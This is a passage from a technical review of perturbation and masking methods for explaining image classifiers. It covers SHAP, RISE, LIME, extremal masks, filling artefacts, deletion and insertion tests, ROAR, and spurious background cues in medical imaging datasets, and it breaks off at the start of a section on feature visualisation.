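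Instead of replacing a hidden feature with a single baseline value, SHAP averages the model's output over all the values the feature might have had, given the features that are still visible (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*). To hide the snow around a reindeer, an engineer would have to run the classifier on the animal in every setting where such an animal occurs and average the results, weighting each setting by how often it occurs.

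Nobody has every realistic picture that matches the visible part, so practical versions of SHAP approximate the average over them. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, fills the hidden part with values from other examples, even if they don't suit the visible part, so a reindeer may end up in a kitchen. A cruder version uses each feature's average value. Covert and colleagues argue in *Explaining by Removing* that the full average is the only option consistent with the ordinary rules of probability, but acknowledge that it is hard to compute.

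### Which output to explain

Most of these methods explain the score or probability of one class for one photograph, and the choice of class can change the map completely. When Petsiuk and colleagues gave ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, a photograph of several sheep, it reported a cow as well as sheep. The RISE maps showed that the network had recognised only the white sheep and mistaken a black one for a cow. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep, which is consistent with the maps but not tested by them.

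An engineer can also explain the model's error. If black fleece makes a classifier call a sheep a cow, the fleece raises the probability of "cow" but makes the answer less correct. For a model that writes captions, an engineer can explain the probability of the next word. Petsiuk and colleagues made separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in the same caption.

Hiding parts of the input can also show what affects a value inside the model. Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the total activation of one channel at each position of their grey square. The activation fell sharply when the square covered the structure shown in their reconstruction of the channel, which is good evidence for the reconstruction. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, looked for the pixels that a vision transformer needs to keep an output unchanged. They did this for the class probability,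 the list of numbers that summarises the whole image, and the lists that describe the patches. For a single photograph, the three maps highlighted different regions.

### From many masked copies to one map

A photograph cut into 196 patches has 2¹⁹⁶, or about 10⁵⁹, possible combinations of hidden and visible patches. No one could test them all or take in that many results, so each method tests some of the combinations and summarizes the results.

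The simplest method slides a square across the photograph, hiding one region at a time. A region's attribution is the output for the intact photograph minus the output with that region hidden. Smaller steps require more runs. In a comparison by Petsiuk and colleagues, a square 64 pixels wide moved 8 pixels at a time, which gives 441 positions in a photograph 224 pixels wide. The method never hides two distant regions together, so it cannot detect when one compensates for the loss of the other.

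RISE hides many regions at once, at random:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and keep or hide each cell with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph, with soft edges, and shift it by a random amount.
3. Multiply the photograph by this mask, run the classifier and record the probability of the class.
4. Repeat with new masks, then average the masks, giving each one a weight equal to its recorded probability.

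With pixel visibility running from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible), the formula is:

attribution of a pixel = the sum of (probability × the pixel's visibility) over all masks ÷ (number of masks × average visibility)

Suppose four masks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, and each pixel is visible under two of them. A pixel on the antlers, visible under the masks that gave 0.9 and 0.7, gets their average, 0.8. A pixel in the sky, visible under the masks that gave 0.9 and 0.2, gets 0.55, even though the sky may have contributed nothing. RISE averages the outputs with the pixel visible and does not subtract the outputs with it hidden, so only the differences between values within a RISE map are informative.

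Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 masks for ResNet50 and 4,000 for another network, and some of their maps were still noisy. They chose a coarse grid because hiding single pixels at random can change the output for reasons unrelated to the content, and would require far more masks.

The masks also have to hide every part equally often. The eScience Center's *Masking time-series for eXplainable AI* describes how a similar procedure for time series can fail to do this. The program draws two random values, stretches them over three time steps and hides the step with the lowest value. The middle step's value always lies between the other two, so the mask never hides that step, and the resulting map is invalid. A random shift, like the one in RISE, solves the problem.

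RISE uses nothing from inside the network, so it can serve as a control for methods that do. If a gradient method is no more faithful than RISE, its access to the network's internal signals has brought no benefit. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE this way, with 4,000 masks.

LIME fits a simple model to the masked copies. The engineer greys out random sets of superpixels, runs the classifier on each copy, and gives the copies most like the original the greatest weight. A linear model then predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels are visible:

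predicted output = constant + the sum of the weights of the visible superpixels

The fitting procedure chooses weights that keep the squared errors small, and allows only a limited number of superpixels (ten in Ribeiro and colleagues' image examples) to have nonzero weight. These weights are the attributions. In 2016, explaining one prediction of Inception, an image classifier from Google, took the team about ten minutes.

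Ribeiro and colleagues describe two limits. If a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no set of superpixels can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image. If the classifier is highly nonlinear even for copies close to the original, no linear model will describe it well. The engineer can at least measure the second problem by checking how well the linear model predicts the classifier's outputs for the masked copies.

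SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members. Imagine revealing the parts of a photograph one at a time and noting how much the output changes when each part appears. The change depends on what is already visible, so the Shapley value is the average over every possible order. Let u(S) be the output when only the set of parts S is visible, and d the number of parts:

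attribution of part i = the sum, over all sets S without i, of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [u(S with i) − u(S)]

Lundberg and Lee prove that among methods that give each part one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The attributions must account for the whole output, a property called completeness for Integrated Gradients. A part that is missing from the input must get zero. And if the model changes so that a part adds at least as much as before, whatever else is visible, its attribution must not fall. The proof takes the outputs u(S) as given, so it does not determine what the engineer should put in the hidden area.

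Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if the copies have the right weights. For an input with ten parts, a copy with only one part visible or only one part hidden must have 70 times the weight of a copy with five parts visible. LIME gives high weight only to nearly intact copies, so its attributions generally differ from Shapley values.

### Two different models with the same Shapley values

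Suppose two models each take the same two features, such as a reindeer's antlers and its muzzle. Both features are set to 1, and the baseline is 0. The OR model outputs 1 if either feature is 1, while the AND model outputs 1 only if both are.

Both models return 1 for the intact input and 0 when both features are hidden. With one feature hidden, OR still returns 1 and AND returns 0. The attribution of each feature then depends on the summary:

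| Summary | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when only this feature is hidden | 0 | 1 |
| Rise in output when only this feature is shown | 1 | 0 |
| Average output when this feature is visible (RISE) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the OR model, hiding one feature at a time gives the antlers and the muzzle an attribution of zero each, although the output depends only on them. In the AND model, it gives each of them an attribution of 1, so the attributions add up to 2 for an output of 1.

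Shapley values avoid both oddities. The first feature to appear raises the output by 1 in the OR model, and the second does so in the AND model. The other feature adds nothing in either case. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature one half in both models. The attributions add up correctly, but an engineer can't tell from them alone whether hiding the antlers would change the label.

A linear fit also fails to distinguish the OR model from the AND model if all four combinations count equally. It gives both features a weight of one half in both models, and only the constant differs (0.25 for OR and −0.25 for AND), which a map does not show. LIME counts nearly intact copies more heavily, which moves the weights towards 0 in the OR model and towards 1 in the AND model, so the result depends partly on how steeply this emphasis falls off as more of the input is hidden. RISE separates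 the two models, but it would give 0.75 to a third feature that the OR model ignored.

### The smallest mask that changes or keeps the answer

Another approach is to search for one especially informative mask. Fong and Vedaldi proposed two versions. In the "deletion game", the program looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the class probability. In the "preservation game", it looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep it. For deletion, the program minimises

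λ × hidden area + class probability after hiding

where λ sets how much a larger mask costs. The program starts from a simple mask and improves it step by step with gradients, so this method does need access to the inside of the network. Fong and Vedaldi used 300 steps per photograph.

Playing both the preservation and deletion games distinguishes the OR model from the AND model. Showing one feature is enough to preserve the OR model's output, but both must be hidden to destroy it. The AND model needs both features to preserve its output, and hiding either one destroys it. A preservation mask for the OR model can be incomplete, since it may show only the antlers when the muzzle would have worked just as well.

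*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that deletion masks, which remove the evidence for a class, generally cover fewer pixels than preservation masks, which keep it. This would happen if the model needed several parts of the input together, but also if a small artefact could confuse it.

Fong and Vedaldi found that such artefacts are a serious problem. A program that can use any mask will find one that disrupts the network without hiding anything relevant. In one photograph it drew fine swirls along the rim of a cup. In another it added sharp marks to the sky when it should have removed a pole. To prevent this, they made the masks coarse and smooth, and required each mask to work even when shifted by a few pixels. An engineer can check whether the regions these masks highlight matter to the network. For a photograph of a truck,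 another method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring a box there raised the network's probability for "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box based on Fong and Vedaldi's own mask lowered it substantially.

The mask depends on the penalty λ, which has no natural value. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, therefore fixed the visible area at 5%, 10%, 20% and so on, and searched for the best mask of each size. They reported the smallest mask that kept the score at its original level. In a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image. The hidden part may have contained evidence for other classes, though the blur could also have raised the score.

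SEAMS, by Trędowicz and colleagues, is a recent version of the preservation game. They point out that a pixel can have a large gradient even when the same information is available elsewhere in the image, so a sensitivity map does not show which pixels are sufficient. When they compared a vision transformer with a modern convolutional network, each could often keep its output with only a small part of the photograph, but the parts differed between the networks. A mask that is sufficient for one network is therefore poor evidence about another.

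### The missing-value problem

All these methods rely on the network treating the filling as missing information. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested this by blacking out 16×16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs. As they hid more patches, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image hidden, most of its predictions were unrelated to the photograph. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were hidden first.

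Black squares used to hide parts of a photograph can themselves affect the network's prediction. A photograph with scattered black squares is out of distribution for a network trained on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs, and the class it most resembles is "crossword". If blackening a reindeer's antlers lowers the predicted probability of "reindeer", part of the drop may come from the missing antlers and part from the new black shape.

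Jain and colleagues then measured how this affects LIME by explaining the same predictions with eight different filling colours and comparing the highest-ranked superpixels. For ResNet-50, the explanations for different colours agreed little more than random ones. They also hid the highest-ranked parts and counted how often the answer changed. It changed at about the same rate whether the ranking came from ResNet-50's own LIME explanations, those of a second ResNet-50, those of a transformer or a random ordering. The test therefore could not distinguish a real explanation from a random one.

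Blurring a region keeps the picture closer to a normal photograph, but leaves some of the region's information in. Covert and colleagues note that blurring fails to remove large, smooth objects such as mountains, and conclude that it does not fully remove a feature. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can often work out what a small blurred region contained. If blurring a region changes the output only slightly, the region may be unimportant, or the network may still be able to recognise it.

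Filling the gap with generated content can make the picture look natural, but that content is only a prediction of what belongs there. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) gives the example of a dog with its snout masked out. The most likely completion is another snout, so the picture would still contain the feature that the engineer meant to remove. With a less likely completion, the classifier's output would depend on whatever the generator put there.

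The outline of the mask can also give the classifier information. If an engineer hides a reindeer along its exact contour, the classifier can still use the silhouette. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that a classifier may mistake an oval region revealed on a plain background for a balloon.

Some researchers mix several fillings, hoping that their faults will not add up. SEAMS replaces hidden pixels with a blend of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph. The blur preserves the general layout, and the distorted copy stops the program from relying on leftover colour and texture. Even so, Trędowicz and colleagues claim only that their regions are sufficient with this filling. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, use noise with the same average and spread as the photograph, and train the classifier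 on masked images from the start. This includes the filling in the training data, but the explanation then applies to a classifier trained this way, not to one already in use.

### Masking inside the network

Jain and colleagues avoided having to choose a filling by leaving the hidden patches out of a small vision transformer's calculation. Its answers stayed spread across the classes and often remained the same with large parts of the image gone. When they changed, they were usually still related to the original. Because there was no filling, its colour could not affect LIME's explanations. In the test that had failed for ResNet-50, following the transformer's own explanations changed its answer fastest, and following random ones had little effect.

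Convolutional networks need a complete grid. Balasubramanian and Feizi's "layer masking" imitates a photograph with a hole in it:

1. Before each layer, erase everything in the hidden region.
2. Fill a narrow strip just inside the edge of the hole with the average of the neighbouring visible values, so that the network doesn't respond to a sharp border.
3. Apply the layer as usual, and work out which of its results depend on at least some visible input.
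4. Pass only those results on to the next layer, together with an updated mask.
5. At the end, where the network averages over the whole grid, average over the visible part only.

With half of the patches removed at random, ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When the masking was black or grey, hiding random patches did more harm than hiding the most relevant regions first, which would not be expected if masking only removed information. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered squares look like a maze, while the relevant regions tend to form one connected area.

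Layer masking can hide individual pixels, whereas a transformer can only drop whole patches. But layer masking still has to make up a little content along the edge of the hidden area, and transformers remained more robust when the two were compared. Both techniques require access to the network's internal calculations, so an engineer who can only submit images still has to choose what to put in the hidden area.

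### Deletion and insertion curves

Masking can also test a saliency map made by another method, such as Grad-CAM. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on where people think the evidence is.

For a deletion curve, the engineer ranks the pixels by their attribution and sets them to a constant value, starting with the highest-ranked, recording the probability of the class along the way until every pixel has been replaced. The area under the curve is the deletion score. If the map is faithful, deleting the highest-ranked pixels should make the probability fall early, so a smaller area is better. For an insertion curve, the engineer starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, and a larger area is better.

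Suppose a network gives "reindeer" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph. Hiding the pixels a quarter at a time, starting with those one map ranks highest, lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0, so the area under the curve is about 0.23. Using another map's ranking lowers it to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and the area is about 0.54. The pixels the first map ranks highest matter more to the output, provided that the probability falls because those pixels are gone and not because of what replaced them.

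The two curves can disagree because of how the model combines features. In the OR model, the output stays at 1 until both features are removed, and returns to 1 as soon as either is restored. In the AND model, the output drops as soon as either feature is removed, and returns to 1 only when both are restored.

On ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, Petsiuk and colleagues reported these averages:

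| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE came first on both measures without access to the network's internals. But the deletion test suits RISE, because RISE builds its maps by darkening pixels and the test removes pixels by setting them to zero. If black regions themselves affect the network, RISE's maps already include some of that effect. Petsiuk and colleagues filled the missing pixels differently in the two tests because blurring small regions during deletion hardly affected the classifier, while inserting pixels onto a plain background created false shapes. These reasons are sensible, but each score still partly depends on the choice of filling.

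### How the filling changed the results for breast scans

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much that choice matters using 1,022 MRI scans, each of one breast and labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a vision transformer on 792 of the scans and kept 116 for testing. They then compared seven saliency methods, removing patches in four ways. They replaced the patches with black, white or the darkest value in the same scan, or dropped them from the attention calculation. As a control, they also removed patches in random order.

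These are the deletion scores for four of the five methods that explain a particular class (the fifth, GMAR, scored much like Grad-SAM). Lower is better:

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
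| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Under black masking, every method scored close to random, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random. Under attention masking, all four methods were clearly better than random, with Grad-CAM scoring 0.336 compared with 0.512 for random. A researcher who had used only black masking would have concluded that none of the maps contained useful information about the model.

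Grad-CAM's own score hardly moved between the four columns. Most of the change came from the random order, which did far more damage with black patches than with attention masking. Black patches apparently lowered the model's confidence wherever they were, as Jain and colleagues had seen with ResNet-50. Poolpol and colleagues likewise blame out-of-distribution artefacts. Their "black" and "white" were extreme values outside the range of all the test scans. The darkest value in each scan, which does occur in the data, separated the methods from random almost as well as attention masking did.

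Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the ranking of the methods changed with the filling, but the evidence for that is weaker. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout exchanged first place, with small differences and overlapping confidence intervals. With attention masking, Grad-CAM did better on the insertion curve (0.637 against 0.621) and Gradient Attention Rollout over the first 30% of deletions (0.110 against 0.117).

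Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it removes a patch from the calculation completely. That is a good argument, but a wider gap between the methods and a random baseline does not by itself prove that a test is correct. The results also come from one transformer, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues do not know whether the ranking would hold for a stronger model.

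## Hiding parts of the training data

When an engineer masks part of a photograph, for example with a grey square, the output of a trained classifier may change only because the classifier was not trained on photographs masked this way. Training a new classifier on similarly masked photographs largely removes this problem. However, each kind of mask requires its own training run, and the result applies to the new classifier, not the one already in use.

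Engineers retrain classifiers on masked pictures for three purposes. They may hide a region, such as the lesion in every skin picture, to find out whether a classifier can predict the label from the rest. They may hide the parts that a saliency method ranks highest, to test the method. Or they may want a classifier that works on masked pictures, so that later masking tests on it are easier to interpret.

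### Diagnosis without the lesion or the lungs

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, trained networks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions while hiding more and more of each image. They first blacked out the lesion, which left its outline visible. Next they covered it with a black box, which hid the outline but still indicated the lesion's size. Finally they enlarged the box to at least 250 by 250 pixels, or about 70% of the 299 by 299 image. For each type of mask, they trained a network on masked images and tested it on other images masked the same way.

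Their measure was the AUC, which here means the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5, and so did a network that they trained on completely black images. In a follow-up, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, also replaced the background of every picture with the average of the training images. These are the results for 2,594 pictures from the ISIC Archive, a standard collection:

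| Treatment of the lesion | AUC, real background | AUC, average background |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Blacked out, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Under a box | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Under a box covering about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

With the largest box and the real background, the network scored higher than the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists had achieved on 100 intact pictures from the same archive. The two sets of pictures differed, so the comparison is rough. But the network's pictures showed none of the features in the medical criteria that the researchers list. Replacing the background removed more than half of the network's remaining advantage over guessing. The rest may have come from the position of the box, which the researchers centred on each lesion.

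The outline seems to have added almost nothing, since the AUC was 0.773 with it and 0.771 without it. *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset* (Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues, 2020) likewise found that masks preserving the lesion's shape gave no better results than masks that left nothing of clinical value.

It is less clear what the networks did use. In the follow-up, Bissoto and colleagues went through the pictures by hand and recorded seven features the networks might have used: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink marks and patches on the skin. None correlated strongly with the diagnosis. The network may have combined several weak clues, but the researchers think it more likely picked up differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see.

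Chest X-rays gave a similar result during the COVID-19 pandemic. Several teams had reported classifiers with accuracies above 90%, but most had taken all their COVID-19 images from one public collection and the rest from others. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, suspected that such classifiers might be recognising the collection rather than the disease. They blacked out a central square covering most of the lungs and trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to identify which of four collections an image came from. With the largest square they tried, the network distinguished the COVID-19 collection from each of the others with an AUC between 0.93 and 0.99.

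This network predicted the collection each image came from, which in other teams' data coincided with the diagnosis. When Maguolo and Nanni trained it to detect COVID-19, its AUC was only 0.36 to 0.68 on tests where the healthy and pneumonia images came from a collection it had not seen. The collections evidently differ outside the lungs, but the experiment is not evidence that the disease can be diagnosed from that part of the image.

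In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) used 93,203 X-rays from a single collection, PadChest. With a box over the lungs in both training and testing, their network reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.72 and 0.60, so the visible margins must have contained more information than those three details. A radiology resident who examined images with the lungs hidden found only 2 of the 35 conditions present.

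On X-rays from another collection, the network trained with the boxes scored between 0.52 and 0.58. This suggests it had learned clues specific to PadChest. However, the network had trained only on masked images and the test images were intact, so this mismatch may explain some of the drop.

Hiding the important region does sometimes remove the information a network needs to predict the label. In 1,345 photographs of the retina, Sourget and colleagues hid the optic disc, where doctors look for glaucoma. The AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.58 with a mask along the disc's outline, and to 0.44 with a box. The opposite mask, which left only the disc visible, could itself reveal the class. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the images of one class, the network separated the classes perfectly. It had apparently learned to use the size of the disc, which is not in itself a sign of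 glaucoma.

A mask can also be too small. In *Assessing the Reliability of Micro-Doppler Spectrogram Classification from the DIAT-μSAT JPEG Archive*, a network sorted radar images into six classes with 69.54% accuracy although a white mask covered most of each image. Widening the mask by two pixels lowered the accuracy to 53.93%, and widening it by four lowered it to 33.33%. Widening it by eight hid the whole image, and accuracy fell to chance level, 16.67%. The accuracy with the narrower masks doesn't prove that the network used a spurious feature, because some of the real signal may have shown at the edges. An engineer who hides a lesion or a lung should also test wider masks before concluding that the network relies on the background.

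A model can classify images with better-than-chance accuracy from very little of their background. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) describes an experiment with PlantVillage, a collection of plant photographs, in which a model trained on eight background pixels per picture was right 49% of the time, compared with 2.6% by chance. The paper also cites a test of thirteen collections of cancer pathology images, in which networks classified background regions with up to 93% accuracy.

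In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on a large set of questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it beat all the much larger image-reading models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions and the structure of the set must therefore give away many of the answers, so a high score on such a set is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

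### ROAR: remove and retrain

To keep the effect of the filling out of deletion tests, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed retraining the network. Their procedure, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows:

1. Train a network on intact photographs, then compute a saliency map for every photograph in the training and test sets.
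2. In each photograph, replace the 10% of pixels that the map ranks highest with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training photographs and measure its accuracy on the altered test photographs.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results, since training runs differ slightly.
5. Do the same with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.
6. Compare the accuracies with those for a random ranking and for a simple edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

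A map scores better when the new network's accuracy is lower, because low accuracy means that the map highlighted the pixels the network most needed. The procedure requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

They first used artificial data to show why retraining is needed. Only four of the 16 features carried information about the label, and they tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as these features were removed, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the useful ones began to be removed.

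The contrast was even larger for photographs. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. With 90% of the pixels replaced at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore did not come from a lack of information in the remaining pixels. The figures don't show exactly how much of the drop came from the filling and how much from the lost content, because the retrained network may also have learned to get more out of the remaining pixels.

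Here are the accuracies after retraining with the highest-ranked 90% of pixels replaced:

| Ranking | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% |

Removing the pixels that the three basic saliency methods ranked highest harmed the new network less than removing pixels at random, and the same happened at this level on collections of food and bird photographs. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help either. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradient maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than everything else. The figures for both are for versions that start from the plain gradient. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why these two did so well, but they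 noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the picture.

### Why blurred maps score better

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, argue that the shape of the removed area can affect the score more than the quality of the map. They compared two ways of removing pixels that use no information about any model. One erases pixels at random, and the other erases a single rectangle at a random position. After retraining on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, the accuracies were:

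| Share removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so a network can largely make up for scattered gaps, but not for a missing head. A saliency method whose maps form compact patches therefore has an advantage in ROAR whether or not the patches are in the right place.

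Smoothing turns a speckled map into a patchier one. It uses only the numbers in the map, not the model or the photograph, so it cannot add information about the model. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing a signal cannot increase the information it contains about its source. If ROAR measured how much information a map contains about the model, smoothing should not systematically improve the score.

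Song and colleagues tested this on three image collections, with nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, for 81 comparisons. Blurring the map improved the ROAR score in 76 of them, and replacing each value with the highest value nearby improved it in 74. They repeated the test with ROAD (RemOve-And-Debias), a 2022 variant that changes how the pixels are removed, partly because the shape of a mask can leak information about the label. Blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of the 81 comparisons, and using the highest nearby value improved it in 76.

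These counts include only the direction of each change, and some changes were small. The nine kinds of map also included a random one and an edge detector. Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, gave no clear result. Even so, across the unprocessed maps, the patchiness of the removed area accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the collection and how much was removed. Patchiness may therefore explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

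Song and colleagues also use a small example to prove that a saliency map can lose all its information about the model and still get a better score. The "image" consists of the results of two fair coin tosses, and the label is the first result. The model is equally likely to treat the first coin or the second as important. The map gives 2 to the coin that the model treats as important and 1 to the other, so anyone who sees the map knows which coin that is.

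ROAR now removes the higher-ranked half of the image, which is one coin. If the map marks the first coin, only the second remains, and a retrained model can only guess. If the map marks the second coin, the first remains, and the retrained model is always right. The average accuracy is 75%.

Next, process the map by adding up its two values. The sum is 3 in both cases. Give the first coin 3 and the second coin slightly less, say 2.9:

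| Coin the model treats as important | Original map | Accuracy after retraining | Processed map | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 1 | 50% | 3, 2.9 | 50% |
| Second | 1, 2 | 100% | 3, 2.9 | 50% |

The processed map is the same whatever the model does, so it contains no information about the model. Yet ROAR always removes the first coin, and the average accuracy falls from 75% to 50%, which ROAR counts as an improvement. In the second row, the original map correctly shows that the model uses the wrong coin but gets the worst possible score.

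Song and colleagues think researchers can still use ROAR, but should report how patchy the maps are along with the scores and should not rank saliency methods by ROAR alone.

### What the data contain and what a model uses

The coins show a general limit of retraining, which matters just as much for the skin and lung experiments. Suppose that a collection has equal numbers of reindeer and cows, and that every reindeer photograph carries an agency's watermark in one corner. Either the watermark or the animal is enough to give the label. One network has learned to use only the watermark and another only the animal. With invented figures, and assuming that the filling itself does no harm, tests on the two networks would look like this:

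| Test | Network that uses the watermark | Network that uses the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Intact photographs | 98% | 98% |
| Watermark hidden, same network | 50% | 98% |
| Animal hidden, same network | 98% | 50% |
| Watermark hidden, new network trained | 98% | 98% |
| Animal hidden, new network trained | 98% | 98% |

The last two rows are the same for both networks because a new network is trained from scratch on the masked photographs. If the engineer hides the watermark, the new network learns to recognise the animal. A faithful saliency map for the first network would highlight the watermark, but removing the watermark and retraining would leave the accuracy at 98%, so the map would fail ROAR's test. If the engineer hides the animal instead, the new network learns the watermark. This proves that the photographs contain a spurious feature that a network could exploit, but not that either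 of the old networks exploits it.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the original and that duplicated information can keep accuracy high. They tested several levels of removal because they expected accuracy to drop sharply once the last copy was gone. In the watermark example, however, the original network ignores both the animal and the sky, so a faithful map need not rank the animal above the sky. The drop would then come only at high levels of removal and would not show that the map was right about the watermark.

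The same ambiguity affects models that answer questions about images. *Mirage* shows that a text-only model can do well on X-ray questions, but that model was never given images, so it is not an example of a model ignoring them. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that a model that ignores the image can reach nearly the same training error as one that uses it. Training then does little to favor either model. Across the ten domains the paper covers, seeing the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points, so the ambiguity is much greater in some domains than in others.

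To find out what an existing network relies on, an engineer has to test that network. Sourget and colleagues tested the network they had trained on full X-rays, and for all five conditions they studied, it did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. This is more direct evidence of reliance on the area around the lungs than results from the retrained networks. But the network had never trained on masked X-rays, so the black filling may have affected the two kinds of image differently.

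### Networks trained to accept masks

Formby and colleagues got round the problem by including masked pictures in the training from the start and then testing the resulting network itself. Some standard training recipes already put grey patches on the photographs to improve accuracy. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained this way handled grey masks far better than an ordinary one.

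A network accustomed to grey patches can still use the silhouette that a mask leaves. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi cut each object-shaped mask into four quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. The amount of grey stayed the same, but the outline no longer revealed the object. They then compared the network's accuracy with the intact and broken masks. For sunglasses, accuracy fell less from the broken mask to the intact one under grey or black masking than under layer masking, their technique for keeping the hidden region out of the calculation. They concluded that the network was still using the outline, despite its training with grey patches.

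Training also has to cover the kinds of mask that the engineer will use later, which may be impractical if their shapes vary widely.

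## Images generated to activate parts of a network

Masking tests and saliency maps start from a photograph, so an engineer can only use them to discover how a network responds to things in that photograph. Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, avoids this limit by generating a new image. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses dogs' eyes to illustrate the advantage this has, in principle, over looking through photographs. The photographs that most activate a unit for dogs' eyes usually show whole faces as well, so the engineer can't tell whether the eyes or the faces matter. A generated image could show the eyes alone.

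### From noise to an image

The basic procedure is still the one that Erhan and colleagues introduced: keep the weights fixed, start from random noise, and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the unit's activation. With a(x) for the activation that an image x produces and η for the size of a step, each step is:

new x = x + η × ∂a/∂x

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, used 1,000 steps to generate each image. The target of the maximisation can be a single neuron, a channel averaged over the whole picture, or the score of a class. Google's DeepDream maximises the activations of a whole layer.

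Most versions also subtract a penalty for images that look unnatural:

generated image = the x that maximises a(x) − λ × R(x)

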